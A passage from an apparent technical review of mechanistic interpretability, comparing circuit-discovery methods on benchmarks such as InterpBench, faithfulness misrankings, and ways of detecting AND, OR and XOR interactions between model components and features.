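Gupta and colleagues suggest that plain EAP and SP may have performed poorly because both rely on gradients. The gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because training continued until the intervention accuracies reached 100%. This explanation is plausible for classification tasks. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is the probability of the correct answer minus 1, so a network that gives the correct answer a probability of 99.99% has a gradient of only −0.0001. EAP-IG would be less affected because its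 path passes through points where the network is less certain.

If this explanation is right, part of EAP's low score is an artefact of the testbed. A language model is seldom that certain about the next word of ordinary text, so EAP might do better there. But small gradients alone can't fully explain the low score. With two possible answers, the same tiny factor multiplies every edge's score on a given input, so the order of the edges doesn't change. Averaging over many inputs can change the order, because the few inputs on which the network is least certain dominate the average.

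### Newer scores

Tan and colleagues reran the five methods in August 2026 on a different set of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, chosen so that no two had matching programs or circuits. They also measured precision and recall for circuits no larger than the known one. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the known circuit, and recall is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method selected.

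| Method | Mean AUC | Median AUC | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Plain EAP | 0.896 | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Node-level SP | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Even the best methods missed about 40% of the circuit's edges when the recovered circuit was the right size, despite their high AUCs. The median circuit contained only 5.7% of a network's edges, much as in the example above. The ranking of the top methods also depends on how they are scored. These AUCs use every available threshold, and when Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes instead, EAP-IG had the highest median.

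Plain EAP does much better here than the 2024 result suggests, and its mean is well below its median, which points to a few bad failures. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, an October 2026 study by Geng, Zhang and colleagues, shows the same pattern with a different measure. They ran EAP on ten InterpBench models and checked how often the circuits it found gave the same answer as the full model. The average was between 96% and 100% on eight models, but 59% and 26% on the other two. EAP-IG's circuits never averaged below 99.7%. The gradient problem therefore seems to be concentrated in particular models, so EAP can look good or bad on a small benchmark depending on which models it includes.

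Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network on 25 models with known circuits and tested it on the 16 test models. The network exchanges information between related edges before scoring them, but still outputs one number per edge. Its median precision was 0.53, compared with 0.38 without the exchange. Tan and colleagues chose this design partly because edges can interact, but they note that the comparison doesn't establish that interactions explain the improvement.

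The wider benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes one InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit and uses AUC to score how well methods recover its edges. The rest of its circuit track uses ordinary models with no ground-truth circuit and measures how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant of EAP-IG had the best average performance on the benchmark.

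### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

On an ordinary model, researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how well it preserves the model's output when they replace everything outside it. A high score can be weak evidence that the circuit has the right components. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested six algorithms on GPT-2 small's IOI task, and one found a circuit that had a perfect faithfulness score under ablation but contained none of the attention heads in the published circuit. This doesn't prove the algorithm wrong, since there are doubts about the published circuit, but the two circuits can't both be complete lists of the heads involved.

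Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models. For each task, they started from the known or published circuit and replaced between one part and 75% of its parts with an equal number from outside it, so all circuits for a task were the same size. They made 30 random versions at each replacement level.

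They computed two scores for each circuit. Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts. Agreement is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. Both tests replace the signals outside the circuit. The agreement test always uses activations from other inputs, while the faithfulness test uses activations from other inputs ("swap"), average activations ("mean") or zeros ("zero"). The table gives the percentage of circuit pairs on the InterpBench models that are misranked, meaning that the circuit with lower agreement has higher faithfulness.

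| Task (InterpBench number) | Known vs. altered: swap | mean | zero | Two altered: swap | mean | zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 113 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Divide by the maximum (97) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| Reverse the sequence (2) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 36.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 25.1 |
| Halve the second half (82) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 23.9 |
| Return the last element (111) | 5.0 | 15.6 | 77.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 70.2 |
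| Double the first half (45) | 0.0 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Mirror the first half (58) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 39.9 |
| Swap alternate neighbours (93) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 71.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 70.1 |
| Swap consecutive numbers (103) | 6.7 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 20.8 |
| Normalise frequencies (25) | 9.3 | 12.7 | 37.3 | 16.3 | 21.6 | 48.1 |

In some cases an altered circuit scored higher than the known one despite reproducing much less of the model's behaviour. With swapped activations, however, misranked pairs that included the known circuit were nearly tied, with an average difference in agreement of at most 0.34 percentage points in any task. Of the 4,787 misrankings between two altered circuits with swapped activations, 1,138 involved a gap of at least 5 points.

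Zeroing gives the worst results. On task 93, the misranked pairs that included the known circuit differed by 61 points on average. The zero-ablation results described earlier suggested that InterpBench models are poorly suited to testing zeroing, but zeroing also misranked 53% of the pairs of altered circuits on a pretrained model's year-comparison task.

Faithfulness also misranks some circuits that discovery methods return. Among circuits that the same method found for the same task, faithfulness measured with swapped activations misranked 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs on InterpBench, depending on the method, and 13.2% to 24.4% on the pretrained models. Most of these mistakes were small, with average gaps of at most 0.34 points on InterpBench and between 0.9 and 2 points on the pretrained models.

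These rates measure a conflict between two behavioural scores, neither of which measures how many planted components a circuit contains. Agreement with the full model is also a poor guide to that number. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full model at least as often as the known circuit of the same size did, so choosing the circuit with the highest agreement would not reliably pick out the planted one.

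Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements, which change the inputs of the remaining components. In 100 selected misrankings, they restored some of the original outside signals, trying up to 50 random subsets per case, and checked the successful subsets on new prompts. This reversed 96 of the misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the context, but showing that the original context favours the better circuit would also require knowing how often the same search reverses correct rankings. In the terms used here, this dependence is an interaction, since the effect of the components inside the circuit changes with the signals from outside it.

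A task may also have more than one correct circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models (open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using a copying task with common or rare words, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In the four larger models, a core shared by most word-frequency groups was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Scoring against an answer key that lists only one such circuit would wrongly penalise the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping all outgoing edges of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

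That difference also affects InterpBench. When Geng and colleagues converted its circuits for their tests, they had to keep every outgoing edge of each component, because the listed edges alone can omit contributions the circuit needs. If a method reports one of these unlisted edges, the AUC counts it as a false positive, even though the network may use what the edge carries.

### Asking what each component does

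Once a circuit's edges have been listed, the circuit still has to be explained. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark for this step that uses 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. A language-model agent receives a circuit and five input-output examples. It must assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and state the task of the whole circuit. The agent inspects activations, forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it with an intervention, and revises the hypothesis if the test fails.

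Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. The last column comes from a separate test, graded by humans, on ten components of an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

| Agent's model | Correct roles | Description quality | Correct tasks | Code that ran | Llama components correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
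| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

Newer models have replaced these, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. However, the role scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention heads, which matches the total of 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers", and 120 MLP layers, which matches the total of 72 "mappers", 33 "combiners" and 15 "indicators". If the roles do divide this way, calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would be right 64% of the time without any experiment.

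The combiners are probably the components most likely to contain an interaction. An agent that got all 33 wrong and everything else right would score 80%, slightly more than the best agent. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether agents recognise where a network combines its variables.

An agent can often guess the task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed workflow. It named the task correctly as often as their own agent with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network. With the workflow, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations in a sample of 17 components, but many of the planned experiments tested only part of the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but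 almost half of its code failed to run.

The Llama test is small, but it suggests that choosing a tool by its results on planted circuits is risky. Gemini wrote the best descriptions and task statements on the benchmark, but it was wrong about seven of the ten components in the ordinary Llama model. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of the answer.

### Finding the participants without the rule

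Edge scores measure whether a method finds the components that take part in a computation. Explaining an interaction requires finding those components, but a method can find them without representing interactions at all. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones and report an edge wherever the weight is not zero. The method has no interaction terms and uses no interventions. On 16 synthetic InterpBench cases, its circuits were about as accurate as those of EAP and EAP-IG. An additive fit can still detect inputs that interact. For example, it explains two thirds of the variance of an AND when each input is present half the time, which is enough to show that both inputs matter.

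An XOR would be harder to recover, and filtering out edges whose scores change sign can make it harder still. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that some edges have positive EAP-IG scores on some samples and negative scores on others, and it improves faithfulness by removing these edges. The instability will often be just noise. But the effect of one input to an XOR changes sign depending on the other input, so this filter could remove exactly the edges that carry the interaction.

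Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, come closer to locating where a network combines information. They trained transformers on short proofs that need either one logical rule or several, and looked for components that appear in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its single rules. In a model whose weights were mostly zero, ablating these components lowered accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs. This suggests which components are specific to the combination, but not what they compute. The comparison also depends on how the circuits are extracted. Two versions of their model seemed to share most of their important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

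Even perfect edge scores can fail to show how a network combines its inputs. Suppose two edges carry a and b to a part of the network that computes their average (a + b)/2, the AND ReLU(a + b − 1), or the OR min(a + b, 1). If a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, EAP-IG gives each edge a score of size 0.5 in all three cases, even though the second differences are 0, +1 and −1, respectively.

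## Finding components that act jointly

Patching in both directions can distinguish a sum, an AND and an OR that otherwise get the same scores. Noising starts from the clean run and gives one component its corrupted value. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one component's clean value. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both directions to sort a circuit's connections into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which add their inputs.

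### Noising, denoising and three gates

Suppose two inputs, A and B, both have the value 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run.

| Gate | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both corrupted | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A and B | neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | neither | A and B |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B | A and B |

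Noising compares the first column of outputs with the two middle columns. Like any removal of a single input, it makes both inputs of an OR look irrelevant. Denoising compares the last column with the two middle columns. Restoring one input switches on the OR but doesn't change the output of the AND.

Most circuit discovery methods use noising, so they tend to miss ORs. How much they miss depends on how they search. If ACDC corrupts one input of an OR, the output stays the same, so ACDC leaves that input corrupted. Corrupting the other input now changes the output, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore finds only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the search order.

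Chen and colleagues checked this on a one-layer transformer whose weights they set by hand. An activation function receives x, the sum of two attention heads' outputs. The function is ReLU(x − 1) for the AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for the OR, and ReLU(x) for the ADDER. Each head outputs a constant 1, except in the ADDER, where the second head outputs 1.5. Ablating a head sets its output to zero. The table shows how many of the two heads each method found. Edge Pruning learns a mask over edges, much like edge-level subnetwork probing.

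| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge Pruning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three methods found both inputs of the ADDER in either direction. EAP missed the OR completely because it uses the slope at x = 2, where the OR's function is flat. The test confirms the logic but is otherwise very easy, because the model has no irrelevant heads that a method could wrongly flag.

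To find every input of every gate, Chen and colleagues run each search with both noising and denoising. ACDC adds the two changes in output and compares the sum with its threshold, EAP adds its two gradient estimates, and Edge Pruning averages two masks. Edges count as AND if only noising finds them, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

On GPT-2 small, the labels roughly matched the effects of removing edges. Removing two AND edges into the same component did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The combined searches also gave more stable circuits. With 1,000 edges on the name-prediction task (IOI), pairs of combined Edge Pruning circuits from different random seeds differed by about 90 fewer edges, on average, than pairs of noising-only ones. The combined circuits were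 no better at preserving the model's output, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are superior.

The labels don't reliably show how common each gate is. ACDC returned the three kinds of edge about equally often, while Edge Pruning returned mostly ADDER edges from the same model. The labelling rule also constrains the counts. It works only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size, because a larger noising circuit would include extra ADDER edges, which the rule would mislabel as AND. But if the two circuits are exactly the same size, the rule must label as many edges AND as OR, whatever the model computes.

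### XOR and the missing minus sign

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. XOR is a counterexample if the gates have only positive inputs. Switching an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output of these gates or any combination of them, but switching on the second input of an XOR when the first is already on turns the output off.

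The claim becomes true if subtraction is allowed, because XOR equals OR minus AND, and every function of 0/1 inputs is a signed sum of ANDs. Transformers can subtract because they have negative weights. But a network that computes XOR doesn't need separate components for OR and AND. An MLP layer can add the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(a − b), which is active when only a is present, and ReLU(b − a), which is active when only b is present.

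The next table shows how the labelling rule applies to such cases. The noising effect is how much the output falls when A is corrupted, and the denoising effect is how much it rises when A is restored.

| Rule | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Label for A's edge | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | AND | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | OR | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | ADDER | 0 |
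| XOR | −1 | 1 | ADDER | −2 |
| A but not B | 0 | 1 | OR | −1 |

The method measures changes in the output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so it cannot distinguish an effect of −1 from an effect of 1. It therefore labels XOR's inputs as not interacting, although XOR has the largest interaction in the table. It also gives the edges of "A but not B" two different labels, because it labels B's edge as AND.

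An XOR also gives the same output on the clean and corrupted runs when both inputs change, so such a pair of prompts is useful only if something else in the network changes the answer. If the prompts differ only in A, then B has the same value in both runs, so patching B in either direction has no effect and fails to detect it.

Keeping the signs would help a great deal, because in every row the noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the second difference. When many components differ between the two runs, the same subtraction gives the interaction between A and all the others taken together, so it shows that A interacts with something but doesn't identify which components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from causal mediation analysis. It finds that a component's noising score contains, besides the effect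 through that component, terms for how this effect depends on the states of other components. It also finds that, in GPT-2's IOI circuit, components whose importance depends on others either go undetected or appear more important than they are.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known OR-like case in a real model is in the IOI circuit. If a prompt mentions Alice and Bob and ends with "Alice gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Bob". Three attention heads, the primary name movers, copy "Bob" to the output. Eight backup name movers can also copy it, and they become important when the primary ones are weakened.

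Erramilli measured the margin, the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice", while replacing groups of heads with their average activations. Removing the primary heads lowered the margin by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. If the effects were additive, removing both groups would lower it by 0.813, but doing so lowered it by 1.869. If the intact model's margin were 1.5, the additive estimate would leave "Bob" ahead by about 0.69, but the measured effect would put "Alice" ahead by about 0.37.

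This is only partly an OR, since in a perfect OR removing either set alone would have no effect. Here, removing the backups has an effect of 0.350 while the primary heads work and 1.869 − 0.463 = 1.406 once they are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a set of primary components and ranks the others by how much more damage their ablation then does. On IOI it recovers the documented backup heads. However, a researcher has to supply the primary set first, and a completely dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant component until the primary is gone.

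In this circuit, the primary heads interact more strongly with the negative name movers than with the backup heads. The negative name movers are two heads that write against names that earlier heads have copied. Averaged over eight prompt formats, removing them raised the margin by 2.270, and removing the primary heads lowered it by 0.304. If these effects were additive, removing both sets would raise the margin by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, because the negative heads have little left to suppress once the primary heads are gone. The gap is 1.830, compared with about 1.08 for the primary and backup heads on the same prompts.

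Both interactions have the same sign, although the backups duplicate the primary heads' work and the negative heads oppose it. The table above has the same ambiguity, because "A but not B" and OR both have a second difference of −1. Distinguishing backup from suppression also requires the single effects, which here have opposite signs.

A large interaction between whole groups can still add little to ordinary predictions. In a second experiment, Erramilli removed 239 different subsets of these heads and predicted the margin from the number of heads removed in each group. An additive model reached an R² of 0.752 on held-out subsets. Adding an interaction term for primary and backup heads raised this to only 0.774, while a term for primary and negative heads raised it to 0.887. Few subsets come close to removing both the primary and the backup group, so the data contain few examples of the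 case where backup matters most.

### Learning which sets to patch

One would like to find such groups without knowing any of them beforehand, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, introduced a method called JuntaLearner that learns which sets are worth testing. It gives every head a trainable number and repeats three steps:

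1. It adds random noise to these numbers and selects the k heads with the largest results.
2. It patches all k heads at once with their values from an alternative prompt and measures how much the margin for the correct answer falls.
3. It updates the numbers by gradient ascent, in favour of heads whose inclusion increases the damage.

The set size k shrinks during training. For GPT-2, it goes from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets can include a primary head together with its backups, so their full joint effect appears. Smaller sets then help separate the members. The final ranking uses gradients summed over the whole run, with a cap to keep one lucky draw from dominating.

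JuntaLearner can also hold "witnesses", which are components downstream of the patched set, at their values from the original run so that they cannot compensate. On IOI, this raised the effect of the primary heads from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of the backup heads from 0.74 to 0.60, so the primary heads then had the larger effect.

The reversal matches the roles earlier researchers assigned to these heads, but it is weak evidence that the second ranking is more correct, because pinning changes the question from what happens when the primary heads fail to what would happen if nothing took over for them. The first ranking is not stable either. Erramilli's experiment, which used different prompts and average activations as replacements, ranked the primary heads above the backups without any pinning.

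Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared whole rankings on five tasks in each of three language models. The scores below are averages over circuits of different sizes, weighted toward small circuits. Specific damage is the harm to the task itself minus the average harm to other tasks.

| Ranking | Damage when removed | Behaviour preserved | Specific damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
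| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The first row is optimistic because it uses the best-scoring setting for each task and measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely improves on patching one head at a time. Its main practical advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, exact patching took up to 97 minutes and JuntaLearner took about 15. Starting with large sets improved its scores compared with training on single heads throughout. But pinning all available witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2, even though pinning had put the primary heads first in that model.

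All of this evidence comes from natural models, in which nobody planted a primary route and a backup, so we can't tell whether the remaining disagreements are errors. JuntaLearner also ranks heads individually, and even a perfect ranking would not show which heads back up which.

### A planted system with 64 components

Erramilli's planted system provides a known answer and tests whether a method can recover the interacting pairs themselves. It is a formula with 64 inputs that stand in for components, rather than a trained network. If an intervention pushes component i by an amount proportional to aᵢ, the response is

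y = Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢaⱼΓᵢⱼ,

where xᵢ is a main effect, Γᵢⱼ is the interaction of a pair, and the second sum runs over all pairs. There are 64 possible main effects and 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible pairs, or 2,080 candidates in total. Only four are nonzero. They are two main effects, one pair whose members have no effect alone, and one pair that models redundancy.

Testing every pair separately would take 2,016 measurements. Sparse recovery needs far fewer because each measurement changes many components at once. Suppose each aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. To estimate Γ₃,₇, one multiplies each response by a₃a₇ and averages over all measurements. The term a₃a₇Γ₃,₇ contributes Γ₃,₇ every time because (a₃a₇)² = 1. Every other term is positive about as often as negative, so it tends to cancel. Each measurement therefore provides some information about all 2,080 coefficients.

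The cancellation is imperfect with few measurements, so Erramilli uses orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure selects the candidate that correlates most strongly with the responses, refits all candidates selected so far, subtracts the fit, and searches the remainder for the next candidate.

Erramilli first gave every method a generous 256 measurements with little noise. Pair-aware recovery predicted the effects of new interventions almost perfectly. Five additive methods stayed below an R² of 0.5: attribution patching, two versions of it with fitted corrections, patching one component at a time, and sparse recovery without pair terms. More data would not have helped them, because a sum of single-component effects cannot represent the planted products.

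The next table shows what recovery required at two intervention sizes, ε = 5 and ε = 8. Recovery counts as successful if R² is at least 0.95 on new interventions and recall is at least 0.99 for the planted pairs.

| | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements needed without gradients | 64 | 72 |
| Curvature queries needed with gradients | 12 | 24 |
| R² from the correct pairs without main effects | 0.36 | 0.60 |
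| Largest tested noise with good prediction and recall | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Largest tested noise with good recall | 0.05 | 0.2 |

By a standard rule of thumb, finding four terms among 2,080 takes about 4 × ln(2,080/4) ≈ 25 measurements. More were needed, partly because wrong candidates can resemble correct ones by chance. With 25 random ±1 measurements, the most similar of the other 2,079 candidates typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with a given correct one. With 64 measurements, this falls to about 0.44.

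### Finding a pair and predicting its effect

Locating interactions and making accurate predictions are separate goals that a single score can easily mix up, as the third row of the table shows. A method that uses only curvature finds exactly the right pairs but explains only 36% of the variance at the smaller intervention size, because it leaves out the main effects. A testbed that scored this method on prediction would fail it even though it had located every planted interaction.

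The same row shows how much the intervention size matters. Erramilli divides each response by ε, so main effects stay constant while pair effects grow in proportion to ε and their variance in proportion to ε². If main effects and pairs are uncorrelated, a pair share of 36% at ε = 5 implies a share of about 59% at ε = 8, close to the reported 0.60. The best possible additive method would then reach an R² of about 0.64 at ε = 5 and 0.41 at ε = 8. The headline result that additive methods stay below 0.5 is for ε = 8, and it probably would not have held at ε = 5.

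Interactions this strong are not typical of the real models in the same study. The additive model of GPT-2's name movers reached 0.752. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli pushed activations in eight layers along directions related to harmful requests and predicted how strongly the model leaned towards refusing. An additive model had an R² of 0.9829, and adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers raised it to 0.9835. A method could pass the planted test and still have too little signal to find an interaction that small.

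With 96 measurements, recovery also found the right pairs at four to five times the noise level that accurate prediction allowed. Identifying a pair only requires its estimated coefficient to stand out from those of the wrong candidates, whereas prediction requires the coefficient's actual value. An auditor who wants to know which components to examine can therefore tolerate noisier measurements than one who wants to predict what will happen when they are switched off.

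Some irrelevant components can't be told apart from causal ones, however little noise there is. Erramilli gave an irrelevant component the same pattern of changes as a causal one in all training measurements, so no algorithm could tell from those data which was causal. Changing the two components independently in a separate set of interventions removed the false alarm. Erramilli suggests a harder test, in which a false pair looks like a true one. That case matters more for interactions, because two pairs can have identical products aᵢaⱼ across a set of measurements even though all four components vary.

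### What the quadratic formula makes easy

The planted response is exactly quadratic, and the pair-aware method fits the same products that the formula contains. This gives the method an advantage, the size of which depends on the type of measurement.

If every component is either on or off, assuming that two components interact through a product restricts little, because any interaction between two 0/1 inputs is a product. Leaving out interactions among three or more components is the larger simplification. GPT-2's name movers, for example, also have a three-way interaction. With 64 components there are 41,664 possible triples, so a search that included them would have about 20 times as many candidates as a search over pairs alone.

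The assumption is much stronger for curvature queries, which use Hessian-vector products to measure how the gradient changes along a chosen direction. Each query returns 64 numbers, one per component. The natural baseline is therefore 64 queries, one along each component, which would reveal every pair in the formula without sparse recovery. Sparse recovery reduces this to between 12 and 24 queries, a far smaller saving than the comparison with 2,016 suggests.

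A curvature query also describes a function only near one point. The curvature of a quadratic formula is the same everywhere, so Erramilli could convert it exactly into the effect of a large intervention. But like other derivative-based measures, a curvature query would not detect the interaction in the toy neuron ReLU(a + b − 1).

The system also assumes that someone has already chosen the right 64 components. If a planted interaction were between two directions that were each spread over many components, it would appear as many small pair effects, and sparse recovery would lose its advantage.

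### Searching for larger interactions

Two methods extend the search from pairs to larger groups. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe a method that masks random parts of a prompt and finds the interactions behind the changes in output. It can handle about 1,000 words or sentences. SPEX writes the output as

f(m) = Σ (−1)^(number of members of S with mᵢ = 1) · F(S),

where m is a list of 0s and 1s that records which inputs the method masks, and the sum runs over all sets S of inputs. F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of the set. With just two inputs, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the second difference.

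SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into 256 groups, and it can measure only the total of each group. If a group contains just one large coefficient, SPEX finds the set of inputs it belongs to by repeating the measurements with certain inputs flipped, so that masked inputs become unmasked and vice versa. The coefficient changes sign whenever its set contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. Over several flips, the sign changes form a pattern that identifies the set. SPEX takes the flips from an error-correcting code, which makes the pattern readable even when small coefficients disturb it. For 100 inputs and interactions of up to five inputs, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, although there are more than 75 million sets of five.

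Kang and colleagues evaluated SPEX on real tasks. The closest they had to ground truth was HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset in which people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did, but the model may have relied on something other than what people marked.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It fits boosted decision trees to the masked outputs and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. It uses trees because interactions in language models seemed to be hierarchical. On samples from two tasks, when a set had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one of its members did too.

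Much of this hierarchy may come from the choice of coefficients. An AND of five inputs has 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the inputs, so a model that computed only ANDs would look perfectly hierarchical. Both methods will miss a 20-way AND, like the ones in Archipelago's test, because it has over a million coefficients of about one millionth each, which is far from sparse.

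Butler and colleagues tested their choice of trees on two planted functions. For the hierarchical function, they drew ten random sets of five inputs and gave random coefficients to these sets and all their subsets. Boosted trees did far better on it than random forests, neural networks or an additive model. For the "peak" function, they gave coefficients only to the ten sets, and boosted trees did badly.

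The peak function is a sum of five-way XORs. Splitting the data on any one input leaves the average output unchanged in both branches, so even a first split on a relevant input doesn't improve the fit of a tree that grows one split at a time. Erramilli's planted pair without main effects has the same structure on a smaller scale. It would probably be harder to detect with ProxySPEX than the other planted terms, while SPEX doesn't rely on smaller effects to locate a larger set of inputs.

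Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They took 96 heads from three neighbouring layers, zeroed 5,000 random subsets of them, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They then used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to remove. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with an additive fit. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the effects in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

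Circuit discovery would find no edge between two such heads, because heads in the same layer do not read each other's outputs. Their interaction has to arise in a later component that reads both. But part of the measured interaction may come from the experiment itself. When Butler and colleagues zeroed some heads in a layer, they scaled up the remaining ones to compensate, by a factor that depends on how many were left. Removing one head therefore changed the strength of every other head in its layer, which creates an interaction even between heads whose outputs the model only adds. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it does not by itself explain the increase in later layers, but it makes the size of the within-layer share hard to interpret.

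## Interactions between features learned by sparse dictionaries

A transformer's attention heads are easy to list, so researchers can search directly for interactions between them. To search for interactions between features, researchers usually have to learn the features first with a sparse dictionary. They can then miss an interaction because the dictionary lacks the features involved, or because it contains them but gives no information about how they combine.

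### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which converts an activation vector x into a long list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from that list:

z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and dⱼ, column j of W_dec, is the direction of feature j. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

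‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second favours few and weak features. Newer versions limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each input, while BatchTopK keeps k per input on average, so some inputs can use more than others.

A crosscoder has a single list of strengths, u, for several layers. If aˡ is the activation at layer l, then

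u = σ(Σₗ W_encˡ·aˡ + b_enc) and âˡ = W_decˡ·u + b_decˡ.

Each feature has one strength but a separate direction in every layer.

Both decoders can only add features together. Suppose a model stores two 0/1 features A and B, with values a and b, and their conjunction along perpendicular directions p, q and r of length 1, so that x = a·p + b·q + ab·r. An autoencoder can reconstruct this perfectly with one feature for each direction, but the conjunction is then just another feature in its decoder. The sparsity penalty can even favor a dictionary that doesn't contain A and B. When a and b are both 1, the penalty is 3λ for the three separate features but only about 1.7λ for a single feature along p + q + r. The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary with one feature for "A alone", one for "B alone" and one for "both".

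*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates this effect with a feature for "red triangle" that replaces the features for "red" and "triangle". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. Features of a large dictionary were often combinations of features from a smaller one.

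### Whether the planted features come back

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations, each a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders had the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active.

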